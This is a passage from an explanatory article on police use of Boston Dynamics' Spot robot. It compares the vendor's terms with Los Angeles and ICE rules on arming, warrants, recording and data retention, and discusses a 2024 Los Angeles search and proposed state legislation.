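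Boston Dynamics' terms for Spot prohibit intimidation, but the wording leaves a lot to interpretation. In Hyannis, police used Spot to corner a man who, Ragosa said, was "stunned" by it. Some people would call that intimidation, but Boston Dynamics said it was proud of the robot's part. The terms also prohibit "unstructured" use in the home, without saying whether a police search counts. The company interprets its own rules, and it earns money from the customers it would have to penalise.

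Boston Dynamics limits its liability for injuries involving Spot. Buyers must acknowledge that the robot "may fall from time-to-time" because of its surroundings and that such falls are not defects. The company covers injury claims only when a defect is the sole cause. The customer must generally cover other injuries from its use of the robot, unless Boston Dynamics was negligent. If Spot slips on a wet stair and breaks a resident's leg, the police force would probably have to pay.

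### Rules on police robots, and their gaps

Public rules differ greatly in detail. Los Angeles has some of the most specific, while Miami-Dade's police have said only that they will use Spot in barricade and hostage incidents where it can provide valuable information. The table compares Los Angeles with the minimum in Boston Dynamics' terms and with what ICE had announced by October 2026:

| Subject | Los Angeles police | Terms for US police buyers | ICE |
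|---|---|---|---|
| Arming | Banned, including less-lethal weapons | Banned | No separate rule announced |
| Warrants | Log names who approved each use, and mentions a warrant once | Must obey the law | No separate rule announced |
| Recording | Log notes a use that the operator did not record | Left to the buyer's policy | None announced |
| Data retention | Log gives no time limit | Left to the buyer's policy | None announced |
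| Public reporting | Summary of every use, twice a year | Publish a use policy before delivery | None announced |

The LAPD's ban on weapons is the strictest rule in the table, but it is unclear what counts as a weapon. Boston Dynamics promotes a kit that lets Spot carry a water-based disrupter, which breaks up a suspected bomb with a jet of water (Police1's *Render safe and reduce risk with Spot*). Bomb squads need disrupters, but one could badly injure a person at close range. Listing the permitted equipment and targets would be clearer than banning "weapons", and it would also cover an improvised explosive like the one in Dallas.

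US courts have given more guidance on warrants than police policies have. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that pointing a thermal camera at a home from the street was a search, and in 2013 that taking a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch to investigate was also a search. Sending a robot with a thermal camera into a bedroom would very probably be a search as well, so police would need a warrant, the resident's consent or an emergency.

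The December 2024 search in Los Angeles shows why a log should record the legal basis for entering a home. Commanders approved the robot for the suspect's flat, but officers then found evidence that he might have climbed into the flat next door. The robot searched the neighbour's flat, including the bedroom closet. The emergency may well have justified this, but the log records neither a warrant nor the neighbour's consent. ICE needs an explicit rule even more, because its officers often carry administrative warrants that no judge has signed, and it is disputed whether these ever allow entry to a home.

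Under Boston Dynamics' terms, the company may keep "Robot Technical Data" from customers indefinitely, including images and the geometry of places where a robot has walked. If a police force sends in its logs after a fault, the company could still have a map of somebody's hallway after the police have deleted their own copy. A force could prevent this with a deletion clause or by removing such data before sending the logs.

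Los Angeles also tried to limit surveillance. Its police chief promised in 2022 that the robot would not go on everyday patrols or watch crime suspects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *See Spot spy?* (2022). But the robot has watched suspects during standoffs, so the limit restricts the kinds of incident it is used for without restricting how its cameras are used. This limit is adequate while an officer steers the robot to each incident. Rules for autonomous patrols would also have to cover where the robot may walk, what it may record along the way and who reviews the images.

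Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Kelly that state laws, and ideally federal ones, should set the basic rules because the public can't depend on a company's goodwill. In 2024, Boston Dynamics supported a Massachusetts bill on the responsible use of advanced robots. Boston 25 News said it would be the first law of its kind in the country. Without such laws, residents' protection depends on where they live. If a robot searches someone's flat in Los Angeles, they can look up the incident in a public report, but in Miami-Dade they may have to rely on what the police choose to post.
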